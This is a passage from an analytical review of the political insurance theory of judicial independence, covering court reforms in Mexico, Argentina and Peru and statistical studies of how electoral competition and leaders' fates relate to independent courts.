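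Finkel considers several other causes and finds little sign of them. Some of the old justices drafted a proposal with much wider powers of review, but Zedillo ignored it and dismissed the whole court. Mexico did not receive World Bank loans for judicial reform, and an officer of a human rights organisation told Finkel that such groups had no influence on the design. Zedillo's political beliefs are harder to rule out. His faction of the PRI favoured a democratic opening even if it cost the party power. Finkel infers that this faction had the most reason to want protection, but a president who valued fair competition for its own sake might have proposed much the same court. Her evidence for the insurance motive is the reform's timing and design, rather than statements by PRI leaders about what they feared.

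The ban on electoral cases fits the theory less easily. A party worried about its chances of returning to power should want neutral judges to review electoral rules. But the PRI still benefited from those rules, which had given it 74 per cent of the Senate on 48 per cent of the vote. It let the court hear electoral cases only in 1996, the year before it lost its majority in the Chamber of Deputies. That year it also accepted an electoral institute free of government control. This suggests that the party gave up its advantages gradually as its prospects worsened, although opposition parties were also demanding both changes.

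### How the court ruled before and after the PRI's defeat

The PRI lost the presidency in July 2000 to the PAN's Vicente Fox. Finkel describes five important rulings from the years around that election.

| Ruling | Who lost | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1998: an electoral law in the state of Quintana Roo | The PRI | 11–0 |
| August 2000: secret banking records | President Zedillo (PRI) | Unanimous |
| April 2001: daylight saving time in the capital | The mayor of Mexico City (PRD) | 8–2 |
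| September 2001: the president's power to set the clocks | President Fox (PAN) | 11–0 |
| April 2002: private sales of electricity | President Fox (PAN) | 8–3 |

In Quintana Roo, PRI legislators expected to finish first in the next election with less than 40 per cent of the vote, so they passed a law giving a majority of seats to whichever party came first. PRD legislators challenged the law, and every justice agreed with them. The court reform therefore hurt the PRI while it still governed the country, but the harm was limited because the ruling applied to one state and similar laws survived in nearly half of the others.

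The banking case concerned allegations that a bank had illegally financed PRI candidates in 1994, including Zedillo. The court ordered him to give Congress the records, and he complied within the 30 days allowed. But his party had lost the presidency less than two months earlier, so the ruling does not show that the court could have forced a secure PRI president to obey. Finkel replies that the same justices soon ruled against Fox, who was early in his term.

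The electricity case is the best example of the insurance working. Fox had decreed that companies generating power for their own use could sell more of their surplus to the state. Legislators from the PRI and the PRD argued that the constitution reserved public electricity for the state, and the court annulled the decree. The PRI, now in opposition, had used the court it had created to stop a policy of the president who replaced it. The PRI was still the largest party in Congress and could obstruct Fox's bills there, so the court was most useful against his decrees.

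### Argentina's unfinished bargain

Before Carlos Menem, a Peronist, became president of Argentina in 1989, he had seen that an independent Supreme Court might rule against him. Under his predecessor, Raúl Alfonsín of the Radical party, the court ruled against the government in 37 per cent of decisions between 1983 and 1987, and in 47 per cent during Alfonsín's last two years, when judges were turning against a weak government in the way Helmke describes. In April 1990 Menem had Congress enlarge the court from five seats to nine. Two justices resigned in protest, so he filled six of the nine seats.

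The constitution barred Menem from a second consecutive term. To change this, he needed two-thirds of each chamber to vote for a constitutional convention, and he was unlikely to get enough deputies without the Radicals. Alfonsín, who still led the party, expected that if the Radicals refused, a stand-in for Menem would win in 1995 and Menem would return in 2001, which could mean twelve more years of his rule. Alfonsín preferred to let Menem run again immediately for a shorter term, in return for stronger checks on him.

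Some of those checks went into the 1994 constitution, which required a two-thirds Senate vote to confirm Supreme Court justices and created a council to draw up shortlists for lower-court posts. The parties also agreed informally that three justices would resign and who would replace each of them, so that the government would lose its majority and be outnumbered five to four. Two left promptly, and the Radicals voted for the convention. The third stayed until November 1995, after Menem had won re-election. Menem gave the seat to Adolfo Vázquez, who said he was chosen because he was Menem's friend. Peronist senators violated the Senate's own timetable to confirm him before newly elected senators could take their seats and end the party's two-thirds majority. The Radicals could not enforce the agreement because it appeared in no official document.

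The constitution required the judicial council to be working by August 1995 but left its membership to later legislation. In 1996 the Senate passed a government bill for a council of 23 members, 13 of whom would probably have sided with the president, but opposition deputies blocked the bill. During loan talks in July 1997, International Monetary Fund officials complained about the delay. Menem called a meeting about it but still did not create the council.

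That October, an alliance of the Radicals and a smaller centre-left coalition beat the Peronists in the midterm elections by 45.7 per cent to 36.2 per cent. By December, Congress had passed the alliance's plan for a 20-member council that no party could control, although the Peronists still had a Senate majority and could have blocked it. They then took almost a year to fill the council's seats, and its first judges could not reach the bench before Menem's term finished at the end of 1999.

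The timing fits Finkel's argument well. The IMF had asked for the same council three months before the midterms without getting it, so pressure from lenders is unlikely to explain the change. Public opinion is a stronger rival explanation, because the alliance had campaigned for the council and the Peronists may not have wanted to enter a presidential race as the party that blocked it. The delay also meant that Menem gave up almost nothing by agreeing to the council. With *c* close to zero, even a little protection would have justified it, so his consent does not show that he valued the protection highly. He kept his majority on the Supreme Court, which had much more power to obstruct him while he governed and could shield him from investigation afterwards.

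### Peru's promises to voters

In April 1992, President Alberto Fujimori of Peru closed Congress and the constitutional tribunal with the army's support. His supporters then won 55 per cent of the seats in the assembly that wrote a new constitution, so he did not need an opposition party's votes. The constitution allowed him to seek re-election. The government at first intended to abolish the tribunal permanently and let politicians make the final choice of judges.

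But voters had to approve the constitution in a referendum, and polls in June 1993 showed support for it falling, which Finkel attributes particularly to the loss of the tribunal. The government restored the tribunal and let an independent council appoint all judges, and the constitution passed by 52 per cent to 48 per cent. The tribunal may not have swayed many votes, since the constitution's economic provisions and the re-election clause were controversial too. Foreign governments also wanted evidence that Fujimori was restoring democracy. He could gain support from both voters and foreign governments by promising independent courts, before those courts could limit his power.

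Fujimori won re-election in 1995 with 64 per cent of the vote. From 1996, his majority in Congress put the judiciary under an executive committee and took away the council's power to appoint judges. The tribunal had seven members, and under a law of January 1995 six of them had to agree before it could annul a law, so any two could block an annulment. In January 1997, three judges nevertheless held that a law permitting Fujimori to run for a third term did not apply to him. Congress dismissed all three in May, which left too few judges to annul any law.

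Fujimori's government collapsed in November 2000 amid a bribery scandal. Congress reinstated the dismissed judges and in 2001 reduced the required majority from six to five. By May 2002, the court had decided 20 constitutional challenges and found at least part of the law invalid in 13. The bench still included judges who had given Fujimori little trouble, and they probably became bolder more because politics had changed than because their legal views had.

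Finkel sees the same pattern in Peru as in Argentina, where reforms were implemented only after the president had no prospect of staying in office. Peru supports half of this claim, since Fujimori dismantled the courts while he was secure. But many of those who restored them had opposed him, and the interim president came from another party. They may have wanted insurance against one another, but they were not outgoing rulers seeking protection from a successor.

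Peru's earlier tribunal also shows that close competition is not enough to produce an effective court. Several parties could realistically win power in the 1980s, yet the tribunal, which opened in 1982, did not declare a law unconstitutional until 1990. Such a ruling required six of nine votes, and the governing party could place at least four sympathetic judges, enough to block it. Judges could also seek another term from the body that had chosen them. Mexico's court required a larger share of votes, eight of eleven, but the PAN had influenced the choice of its first justices.

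### Comparisons within Argentina and Mexico

Countries differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of electoral competition. Chavez's *The Rule of Law in Nascent Democracies* reduces this problem by comparing Mendoza and San Luis, neighbouring Argentine provinces that share a national constitution and legal tradition. Parties alternated in power in Mendoza after democracy returned in 1983, while the Peronist Rodríguez Saá family dominated San Luis. Judges were more independent in Mendoza, as the insurance theory predicts.

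Chavez attributes the difference in political competition to the distribution of wealth. An elite with several centres of economic power tends to support several parties, while a single group that controls both the economy and the government can keep rivals from emerging. She argues that a coalition of civil-society groups may still force reform in such places. Her explanation makes the evidence for insurance less direct, because rival business groups might want neutral judges to settle their commercial disputes whatever they expected at the next election. Divided government may also protect judges just because no party is able to punish them.

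In *Elections, Ideology, or Opposition?*, Ingram statistically compared how much Mexico's 31 states outside the capital spent on their courts from 1993 to 2009. He found that new parties needed some electoral competition to gain a foothold, but that beyond a minimum level, more competition had mixed effects on court budgets. Ideology also mattered, and left-wing commitments in particular were associated with higher spending. A budget is only an indirect measure of independence, since a government can pay generously for judges it controls. But if fear of defeat were the main cause of higher spending, budgets should have risen more consistently as elections became closer.

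*Political Competition and Judicial Integrity*, a study of Mexico, likewise found that competition alone poorly predicted which states adopted reforms to insulate their judges. It suggests that the effect of competition is non-linear. Politicians who face weak competition feel little pressure to offer voters better courts. Under strong competition, they resist neutral judges less, but they also have electoral reasons to respect citizens' rights without being forced to, so independent courts may be easiest to create where people need them least.

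Access-to-information laws fit the insurance prediction better than court reforms do, perhaps because they constrain a sitting government less. More competitive states passed these laws sooner, even after allowing for corruption, the party in power and the strength of civil society.

Competition could also affect courts through the civil service. *Testing an Application of the Political Insurance Model* (Bertoli, Garcia and Garoupa, 2022) studies Mexico's state administrative courts, where citizens can challenge officials' decisions. The paper considers future losses caused by disloyal bureaucrats rather than by a victorious rival party. A governor might worry, for example, that officials hired by a previous administration will deny permits to the governor's supporters. An administrative court lets those supporters complain, and the governor can learn something from each complaint about what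 officials are doing. The governor could therefore benefit from the court while still in office. This makes a link between close elections and new administrative courts hard to interpret, because alternation in power both increases the risk of defeat and leaves each government with more officials appointed by its rivals.

### Mexico's elected judges as a test in reverse

If fear of defeat leads a party to accept an independent court, a party that loses this fear should be willing to remove the court. Mexico provided a test thirty years after Zedillo's reform. Andrés Manuel López Obrador, the mayor who had lost the daylight-saving case in 2001, became president in 2018 as leader of Morena, the left-wing party he had founded. In 2023, the Supreme Court struck down his changes to the electoral laws and his transfer of the National Guard, a federal security force, to army control.

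In February 2024 he proposed that voters elect the country's judges. Claudia Sheinbaum, also of Morena, won the presidency that June with about 60 per cent of the vote, and the party and its allies won more than two-thirds of the Chamber of Deputies. They were one vote short of two-thirds in the Senate, and a PAN senator supplied that vote in September. The amendment reduced the Supreme Court from eleven justices to nine, ended the terms of those in office and abolished the judicial council created in 1994. When opponents challenged the amendment that November, seven justices were prepared to review it, one fewer than the eight needed. The amendment survived because of the same voting rule that had limited the court's power over the PRI.

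López Obrador said that the existing judges were corrupt, appointed their relatives and served a wealthy minority, and that electing judges would make them answer to the people. Sheinbaum argued that a president who wanted to control the court would have copied Zedillo, who simply replaced the justices. Her argument has some force, because popular election carries a risk that direct appointment avoids. Critics, including judges' associations and the United Nations special rapporteur on judicial independence, warned that the reform would expose judges to political pressure.

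Turnout in the first vote, in June 2025, was about 13 per cent. Committees representing the president, Congress and the judiciary were supposed to screen the candidates, but Morena's coalition controlled two of these branches and the judiciary's committee stopped work before finishing. Voters could choose only among candidates the committees had let through, which greatly reduced the risk in Sheinbaum's argument. Printed lists of recommended candidates circulated before the vote, and all nine Supreme Court winners appeared on them. Three of the nine were sitting justices whom López Obrador had put forward. The new court opened in September 2025, and the amendment scheduled a second round for the remaining federal judges in 2027. The elected justices have so far worked only under a Morena president, so there is no evidence yet of how they would treat Morena in opposition.

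The insurance theory predicts this sequence, but the landslide both lowered Morena's risk of defeat and gave it the votes to amend the constitution. Between 2018 and 2024, Morena was already well ahead of its rivals but lacked two-thirds of the Senate, and the 1994 court survived. This suggests that Morena's ability to remove the court mattered at least as much as its belief that it would not need the court. López Obrador had also made his proposal before the election, after a series of defeats in court, so he may have acted partly because the court was constraining him more.

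Morena cancelled protection that the PRI and the PAN had negotiated in the 1994 reform and were too weak to defend by 2024. The case is therefore better evidence about whether a successor will honour an earlier bargain than about whether a party will cancel protection it arranged for itself. The arrangement survived when the presidency passed to the PAN in 2000, back to the PRI in 2012 and to Morena in 2018. It ended once a single coalition could amend the constitution with the help of one opposition senator.

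## Statistical tests in democracies and autocracies

Researchers chose Mexico, Argentina and Peru because something striking had happened to their courts, so these cases cannot show how often fear of defeat leads to independent judges. Statistical tests also cover countries where nothing dramatic happened. But researchers have to measure both fear of losing office and judicial independence numerically, and the results depend heavily on the measures they choose.

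### Comparing democracies with one another

*Judicial Independence across Democratic Regimes* (Aydın 2013) reports that Stephenson's early test covered 159 countries. A sample that large has to include many dictatorships, which usually have neither real elections nor independent judges. Including them would produce an association between political competition and judicial independence even if competition made no difference among democracies.

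Aylin Aydın, who later published the study of drafting times as Aydin-Cakir, limited her test to 97 countries with an elected executive and legislature. She expected competition to strengthen courts in advanced democracies and weaken them in developing ones. In a developing democracy, a single ruling that cuts off a party's money or bars its leader may destroy the party, so a worried government gains more from obedient judges. It also has less to fear from the public, since people punish interference only if they hear about it, trust the courts and are willing to act.

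Aydın measured competition by the gap in seats between the two largest parties, as Ginsburg had done for eighteen post-communist countries, and averaged it over 2000 to 2008. In Moldova, the gap was 14 percentage points in 2000, 51 after the 2001 election and 22 after the 2005 election, which averages 34. The averaging removes the changes that the insurance theory is about. Moldova's leading party went from 40 of 101 seats to 71 in the 2001 election and, according to the theory, should have wanted independent courts much less afterwards, but the data include only one observation for Moldova.

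She measured judicial independence with experts' ratings of their own countries. The ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, ranged from 0.64 in Venezuela to 9.09 in Denmark. She measured the quality of democracy with an index from the research organisation Freedom House, after removing the parts that covered courts and elections. As she had expected, competition was associated with more independent courts in advanced democracies and less independent courts in developing ones.

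Some of the countries she counted as developing democracies were barely democratic. Cameroon, where Paul Biya had been president since 1982, had the lowest democracy score in the sample. One of her two illustrations was Pakistan under Pervez Musharraf, a general who took power in a coup and dismissed the chief justice in 2007, months before seeking another term. Epperly repeated her analysis in 2018 and found that her results came largely from counting electoral autocracies such as Russia and Kazakhstan as democracies.

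The seat gap can make such regimes look competitive. After Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, the opposition Communists were the largest party, about nine points ahead of the pro-government party Unity. The contest was close by this measure, yet Vladimir Putin won the presidency in the first round a few months later. Such a country would appear to combine strong competition with weak courts.

Epperly's correction does not settle whether competition harms courts in electoral autocracies. It also does not rule out Aydın's other example, Ecuador, which had an elected president. In 2004, after opponents tried to impeach President Lucio Gutiérrez, he and his allies in Congress dismissed 27 of the 31 Supreme Court judges and replaced them with their own allies. Aydın infers that Gutiérrez did not expect much public anger. If so, he was wrong, because riots broke out after the new judges dropped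 charges against two former presidents, and Congress removed him in 2005.

Gibler, Randazzo and Reid, in *Examining the Development of Judicial Independence*, also accept that the insurance theory does not explain enough until a state democratises. They say that the type of regime and the potential for competition between social groups also influence courts.

### Measuring how much a leader has to lose

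Epperly and Zeng (2025), in *The Demand for Insurance*, object that earlier tests measured only the chance of losing office (*p* in the notation of the first section) and ignored the severity of the loss (*L*), although demand for insurance depends on both. A single person without children has less use for life insurance than the only earner in a large family, even if both are equally likely to die.

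To measure severity, Epperly and Zeng take the share of a country's leaders since the Second World War who suffered prison, exile or a violent death after leaving office. By 1970 this was over 60 per cent in Venezuela, 12.5 per cent in Costa Rica and zero in India. They measure the chance of losing office with an index that Witold Henisz devised. It is 0 if the executive faces no opposition in the legislature, and would reach 1 if a single opposition party held every seat. They then combine the two:

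demand for insurance = competition × (1 + share of past leaders punished).

A country that scores 0.4 on competition has a demand of 0.4 if no former leader has been punished and 0.8 if all of them have been. Without the added 1, demand would be zero in the 57 per cent of observations where no former leader had been punished.

The data cover over 2,200 annual observations of 85 democracies between 1960 and 2006. Epperly and Zeng first compared each country with itself at other times, allowing for national income and the age of its democracy. Higher demand went with more independence in practice, measured on the Linzer and Staton scale that Epperly had used in his work on leaders' fates. In their preferred model, which adds a technique for isolating cause and effect, moving from the first quartile of demand (0.37) to the third (0.57) went with a rise of one standard deviation in independence.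 They liken this rise to the change in Botswana's courts between the late 1970s and the mid-2000s.

A country could make that move in different ways. If no former leader had been punished, competition would have to rise from 0.37 to 0.57. If competition stayed at 0.37, the share of punished leaders would have to rise from zero to 54 per cent. These changes are equivalent in the combined measure, so we cannot tell from the result how much of the effect comes from severity.

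The added 1 also limits how much severity can matter. Under the formula, losing office where every predecessor was punished is only twice as bad as losing it where none was, although many leaders would consider prison or death much more than twice as bad. Suppose one country scores 0.5 on competition and has punished no former leaders, while another scores 0.3 and has punished half of its own. The formula gives the first country slightly more demand, 0.5 against 0.45. If punishment counted five times as heavily, the second would have about twice as much demand as the first, 1.05 against 0.5.

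Epperly and Zeng, in *Supplemental information for “The Demand for Insurance”*, tested other ways of counting punishments. In one version, they counted imprisonment half as much as death and exile a quarter as much, since exile can be comfortable. Askar Akayev of Kyrgyzstan, for example, became a professor in Moscow after losing power in 2005. The results barely changed. When they counted only leaders from the last ten or twenty years, one of their four models narrowly missed statistical significance, but the others still supported the theory.

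Reverse causation is a smaller problem here than it may seem. Independent courts appear to protect former leaders, so a country with weak courts will probably have punished more of them. This would produce a negative association between measured demand and judicial independence, which makes the positive one that Epperly and Zeng found somewhat more convincing.

Their measure leaves out what a leader loses in policy or in chances of returning to power. It also leaves out the cost of constraint, *c*, which they treat as the same everywhere because nobody has found a good way to measure it. They recognise that this cost can vary, citing Democrats in the United States who believe that the present courts obstruct the left more than the right. They suggest that greater danger could make a party more hostile to the courts if it thinks the judges already side with its opponents.

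### Oil, foreign aid and the neighbours' former leaders

Competition and independent courts may occur together because something else, such as a free press, encourages both. Epperly and Zeng therefore use instruments, which are variables that affect the supposed cause and can affect the outcome only through it. For the chance of losing office, they use oil production and foreign aid, because a government with money it did not have to raise in taxes can spend more and is harder to defeat. For severity, they use the share of former leaders whom neighbouring countries had punished, since a president who sees a neighbouring leader go to prison may fear the same fate.

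Oil could easily affect courts directly. A government that relies on oil revenue has less need to convince taxpayers and investors that judges will protect their property, and it may want obedient judges when it takes over an oil company. Oil would then weaken courts while also protecting the incumbent from defeat. The model would count the direct harm to courts as an effect of weak competition, and so would exaggerate how much competition helps courts.

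Aid has a similar problem, though the error could run in either direction. Donors sometimes pay for judicial reform or demand it, as International Monetary Fund officials did in Argentina in 1997, but they also give most to poor countries, where courts may be weak for other reasons. The fate of neighbouring leaders may be a poor instrument too, because countries in the same region often share a legal tradition, a history of military rule and a human rights court. The trial of a former president in one Latin American country may embolden judges elsewhere as well as frighten presidents.

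Epperly and Zeng combine the instruments in a way that causes a further difficulty. Their main instrument is the value of oil production multiplied by (1 + the share of neighbouring countries' leaders who were punished). In a country without oil, this product is zero whatever happened to the neighbours' leaders. In a country with oil, more oil and more punishment both increase the product, although more oil should reduce the demand for insurance and more punishment should increase it.

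The Sargan test checks whether two instruments produce compatible estimates. A low p-value is evidence against the assumption that both are valid. With oil and aid as the two sources of revenue, the p-value was 0.08, meaning that if both instruments were valid, a disagreement at least this large would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time. That is above the usual 5 per cent cut-off, so the test does not reject their validity, but it is fairly close. Epperly and Zeng call the result evidence that the instruments are sound, but failing to detect a fault does not show that there is none. Both instruments also include the same figures for neighbouring leaders, so they could share a fault and still produce compatible estimates. The other versions in the supplement had higher p-values, from 0.29 to 0.82, but they have the same shared component.

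The size of the estimates is another reason for caution. In those versions, the ordinary coefficients, which compare each country with itself, range from 0.01 to 0.04, while the instrumented ones range from 0.40 to 0.79. Epperly and Zeng do not describe the instrumented models as comparing each country only with itself, so part of the gap may come from lasting differences between countries. Errors in measuring demand could also make the ordinary estimates too low. But if the ordinary estimates are closer to the truth, the move between quartiles would go with less than a tenth of a standard deviation of independence, rather than a full one.

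Epperly and Zeng also entered the two parts of demand, competition and past punishment, separately, and both were associated with less judicial independence. That model failed the Sargan test badly, so it is poor evidence that competition harms courts. The estimated effect of competition was positive with oil as its only instrument and negative with aid as its only instrument, but neither estimate was statistically significant. They conclude that the combined measure is the right one. A more cautious conclusion is that demand has a small and consistently positive association with independence within democracies, and that its causal effect remains uncertain.

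### Courts that gain from a divided legislature

The Henisz index measures how much opposition an executive currently faces in the legislature, but a president who faces a hostile legislature may still be popular enough to win again. If courts are independent under such a president, the reason may be legislative opposition rather than a wish for insurance.

In the model by Boston and colleagues, legislators' difficulty in passing laws can have this effect. Some legislators want a reform but find it risky to vote for. They may lose support even if the vote fails, and if it succeeds, they may lose their seats before they can take credit. If judges might make the same change, these legislators can leave it to them.

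For example, suppose a legislator values the reform at 1 if it passes and she keeps her seat, and at 0.5 if it passes and she loses her seat or if the court makes the change instead. She loses 0.1 by voting for it, and she has an even chance of re-election. Her faction has two of the three seats, and there is a 70 per cent chance that her one colleague supports the reform. Voting for it is then worth 0.7 × 0.75 − 0.1, or about 0.43, so she does better to leave it to the court, which is worth 0.5. If her faction had all three seats, the chance that at least one colleague agreed would be 91 per cent, and she would vote for the reform because doing so would be worth about 0.58. She would also vote for it with two seats if her chance of re-election were 90 per cent.

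Boston and colleagues give the example of the Defense of Marriage Act, which barred the United States government from recognising same-sex marriages. In 2009, the Democrats held 59 of 100 Senate seats and 256 of 435 House seats, and their platform opposed the act. A bill to repeal it had 120 co-sponsors but died in a subcommittee. Campaigners went to court, and in 2013 the Supreme Court struck down part of the act. The justices gained influence over policy because the majority was divided, and no party had to strengthen the court in advance.

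Using data from 44 democracies, Boston and colleagues tested whether three kinds of political competition were associated with judicial independence. Courts were more independent in practice where seats changed hands more often and where legislatures were more divided among parties, measured as the chance that two legislators picked at random belong to different parties. Boston and colleagues also included volatility, which is how much an election changed the parties' shares of seats, as a test of the insurance theory, but found no clear association between it and judicial independence.

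That last result is weak evidence against the insurance theory. It rests on only 55 observations from 14 European countries. Volatility also measures what happened in an election, while the theory concerns what a government feared beforehand. A government may expect a heavy defeat and then win narrowly. A large swing may also give the next government enough seats to attack the courts. Boston and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the theory.

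Their positive results do not refute the insurance theory either, because a legislature with many parties also leaves each of them less certain of governing. Boston and colleagues suggest examining when legislatures pass laws that strengthen the courts. Parties that want insurance should pass such laws when they expect to lose, whereas no new law is necessary if courts are only filling a gap that legislators have left. Argentina's judicial council law of 1997, which the Peronists accepted soon after losing the midterm elections, fits the insurance theory better. A good test would also include countries with many parties where the same coalition keeps governing, since the insurance theory predicts weaker courts there and the model of a divided legislature does not.

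### Autocrats who might fall

Autocrats have more to fear from losing power than most elected leaders do. Epperly argued in his dissertation that elections should therefore matter more for courts in autocracies that hold them than in democracies. But most autocrats who lose power lose it to coups or uprisings, so election results are a poor guide to how safe they feel.

Taraleigh Davis's *The “Case” for Independent Courts* (2024) studies autocracies from 1960 to 2010. She first estimated each regime's risk of collapse in a given year from the leader's age, civil unrest and economic crises, all of which a ruler can observe. Each additional point on a ten-point scale of unrest was associated with a risk about 11 per cent higher, and each additional year of the leader's age with a risk about 1.6 per cent higher. Economic crises made no statistically significant difference, perhaps because she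 counts any change in national income greater than 3 per cent as a crisis, which taken literally would include rapid growth.

She then tested whether regimes at greater risk had more independent courts. Across 2,212 observations they did, after she controlled for income, regime type, the court's age and the ruler's time in office. Each additional unit of risk went with a rise of 0.015 in judicial independence, on a scale from 0 to 1. Davis expresses risk relative to a baseline. If one unit equals the baseline risk, tripling a ruler's risk from the baseline would predict courts only 0.03 more independent. By her estimates, doubling a country's income goes with a rise of almost the same size, about 0.026.

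The association is statistically significant but small, and it may not reflect rulers' decisions. Davis does not list controls for each country's lasting characteristics, so some of the association may come from differences between countries that are unrelated to fear of losing power. She also predicts the collapse of regimes rather than the fall of leaders. A ruler can lose a power struggle while his party stays in control. An old ruler who expects to die in office does not need a court to keep him out of prison, though he may want one to protect his family.

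Davis describes other reasons why an autocrat might tolerate independent judges. Lawsuits show what people are angry about and which groups are determined enough to fight. Reliable courts also attract investors, and China's leaders have accepted some limits in commercial cases without accepting them in political ones. A ruler facing unrest needs more information and more investment. He might therefore give judges more freedom in order to stay in power, and the statistics would look the same as if he were preparing to leave office.

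Courts may also be unable to protect a ruler whom soldiers or a crowd have overthrown. Epperly and Zeng say that law is a weak defence against illegal attacks, and they designed their measure to capture only the danger of losing elections. Kazakhstan, one of Davis's examples, gives some reason to doubt that courts can protect an ousted ruler. President Nursultan Nazarbayev gave up his veto over the country's constitutional council in 2017, at 76, and resigned two years later. After violent unrest in January 2022, he lost most of the powers and privileges he had kept.

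### Why a weak government may lean on judges

Maria Popova's theory of strategic pressure, in *Judges and Politicians*, predicts the opposite of what Davis found, but only for regimes that hold competitive elections and lack settled democratic rules. Popova studied about a thousand lower-court decisions in Russia and Ukraine between 1998 and 2004, when Ukraine's politics were more competitive than Russia's. Ukrainian incumbents put more pressure on the courts than Russian incumbents did and obtained more favourable rulings.

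In Popova's explanation, a threatened government gains from obedient judges because they can keep a rival off the ballot, convict the business owners who finance the opposition, or uphold a ban on its rallies. Such rulings do more damage where parties are weak. She says Russia's Liberal Democratic Party would be finished without its leader, Vladimir Zhirinovsky, while Britain's Labour Party could survive without Tony Blair. A secure government can often do without the courts. After the 2003 elections, for example, Putin's government changed the law on party registration instead of fighting its opponents case by case.

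Close competition does not make it much harder for a government to put pressure on judges, because it needs no majority in parliament to do so. It can withhold judges' benefits, send tax inspectors to harass them or ignore their rulings. Competition also increases the number of cases that matter to the government. A dispute over a municipal election or a supporter's company may be trivial to a secure government but important to one that could lose office. More judges then come under pressure, and each has less reason to resist unless the others do.

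Supreme court judges may behave differently. During the uprisings of 2003 to 2005, the supreme courts of Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan sided with the opposition despite considerable pressure, which fits Helmke's account of judges who desert a failing government. A district court judge has less reason to desert. Her ruling on one candidate or one company matters little to the next government, while the present one can punish her immediately. If she rules against the government because she expects it to fall, and no other judge expects this, she may be the only one punished.

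This difference between courts makes national scores hard to interpret. A weak government might give its constitutional court more independence, as insurance or to impress foreign observers, while telling district judges how to decide election cases. The country's score could then rise while ordinary trials became less fair. Popova notes that most research on political insurance concerns high courts, so its findings may not apply to the courts where most opponents of the government stand trial.

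She also doubts that politicians in these regimes can rely on a promise of mutual restraint, because they distrust one another and do not know whether the rules will survive until the next election. Some have other protection, such as compromising material on their rivals that they can threaten to publish if those rivals prosecute them. This protection does not limit them while they govern.

### When a threat leads to protection or to pressure

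The disagreement is largely about whether judicial independence changes a leader's chance of defeat. Epperly and Zeng assume in their formal model that it affects only what happens to a leader after defeat. Popova argues that weak governments want control of the courts because it makes defeat less likely.

In the first section, a sitting government accepted independent courts if *pqL* > *c*, where *q* is the share of the loss that they would prevent. If control of the courts also lowers its chance of losing office by an amount *a*, freeing the judges costs it a further *aL*. It should therefore free them only if

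*pqL* > *aL* + *c*.

The table uses invented figures, with *L* at 100, *q* at 0.5 and *c* at 5. The third and fourth columns give the government's net benefit from freeing the judges, so a negative number means the government does better to keep control.

| Chance of losing office | How far control of the courts could lower it | Net benefit if control cannot affect the chance of losing | Net benefit if it can |
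|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 points | 5 | −5 |
| 50% | 30 points | 20 | −10 |
| 90% | 10 points | 40 | 30 |

The insurance theory says that rulers find independent courts more attractive as their risk of losing office grows. This always holds if control of the courts cannot affect who governs. If it can, though, a government has the strongest reason to keep control when the race is closest, because a few rulings might keep it in office. Once defeat is almost certain, the government has little to gain from obedient judges and may again prefer the protection of independent ones. This would explain why Argentina's judicial council law passed when Menem had no realistic prospect of another term.

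A harsher fate after office (a larger *L*) makes protection more valuable, but it also makes staying in power more valuable, so it does not always favour independent courts. In the even race, courts that prevent half the loss are worth as much to the government as a 25-point fall in its chance of defeat. If controlling the courts lowers that chance by more than 25 points, control is better however large *L* is, and its advantage grows with *L*. Epperly and Zeng assume that demand for independent courts always rises with the share of punished leaders. This is reasonable where courts seldom decide who wins elections, but it could be wrong in the regimes Popova describes.

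High-court judges may also begin to desert a government as it weakens. If they do, *a* falls just when the government most needs their obedience. The government may then give up on its supreme court and concentrate on the police, the election commission and the lower courts.

The effect of a threat to a ruler's power also depends on its source. Old age makes him more likely to lose power but gives him no new reason to control the courts, because judges can't prevent ageing. Unrest does give him a reason, because obedient judges can imprison its leaders. Davis combines age and unrest into one estimate of risk, which may partly explain why the effect she finds is so small. If so, her data should show more independent courts under ageing rulers, and a weaker or even reversed association between risk and judicial independence where the threat comes from protest.

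## Loyal institutions in place of neutral ones

An incumbent that fears defeat can fill the courts, the prosecution service and other independent offices with allies whose terms run past the next election, instead of relying on judges who treat both sides alike. Unlike neutral judges, loyal ones may protect a former minister even from well-founded charges, and they seldom obstruct his party while it governs. In the notation of the first section, they provide higher coverage, *q*, with a lower burden of constraint, *c*.

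The successor, however, has more reason to remove them. It expects hostile judges to block its laws, it gains little by keeping them, and fewer citizens will defend a court everyone knows is partisan. If *s* is the chance that the successor leaves the protection in place, the protection is worth *psqL* to the incumbent instead of *pqL*. The table compares two courts for a party writing a constitution, using invented figures and setting *L* at 100. The neutral court covers half the loss, costs 20 and has a 90 per cent chance of surviving. The loyal court covers 80 per cent of the loss and costs only 1.

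| Chance of losing office | Net value of the neutral court | Net value of the loyal court if it has a 75% chance of surviving | Net value of the loyal court if it has a 25% chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −13.5 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 12.5 | 29.5 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 38.5 | 53.9 | 17.9 |

A party with a 10 per cent chance of losing refuses the neutral court but accepts the loyal one, even if its successor will probably abolish the loyal court. A dominant party may therefore still want insurance, so long as its own allies provide it. For a party in a close race, the choice depends more on how long the protection will last, and the neutral court is better if the party expects a purge. The figures depend on loyal judges staying loyal, which Helmke's research on Argentina gives reason to doubt.

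### Hirschl's declining elites

Ran Hirschl, a scholar of comparative constitutional law, argued in *Towards Juristocracy* (2004) that established elites move power to the courts when they begin to lose control of elected bodies. He calls this hegemonic preservation. It works if the public still regards the judges as impartial and the elite can expect them to share its values. Nobody has to give the judges orders, because they come from the same schools and professions as the politicians who are losing power. Business leaders who want protection for property and markets support moving power to the courts, and so do senior judges, who gain influence.

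Hirschl applied this to Canada's Charter of Rights of 1982, New Zealand's Bill of Rights Act of 1990, Israel's Basic Laws of 1992 and South Africa's settlement. In Canada, he saw a mainly English-speaking federal elite responding to Quebec separatism and to the demands of other minorities. New Zealand is a harder case for him, because its act forbids judges to strike down laws, so parliament gave up little power. Hirschl also found that the four countries' courts used the new rights to protect people from state interference much more readily than to order governments to provide housing or income. That pattern suits a propertied elite, but judges trained in the English legal tradition might have ruled the same way even if no elite had planned it.

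Hirschl and Ginsburg both expect politicians who fear losing power to strengthen courts, so the creation of a court does not support one account over the other, though other evidence could.

| Evidence | Political insurance | Hegemonic preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes the court | Any party unsure of governing | An old elite that is losing ground |
| Who chooses the judges | Rival parties, or a body that none of them controls | People who share the old elite's outlook |
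| How rising groups react | They may accept it, since they could lose too | They resist it |
| Whom the judges protect | Whoever is out of power | Mainly the old elite, in or out of power |

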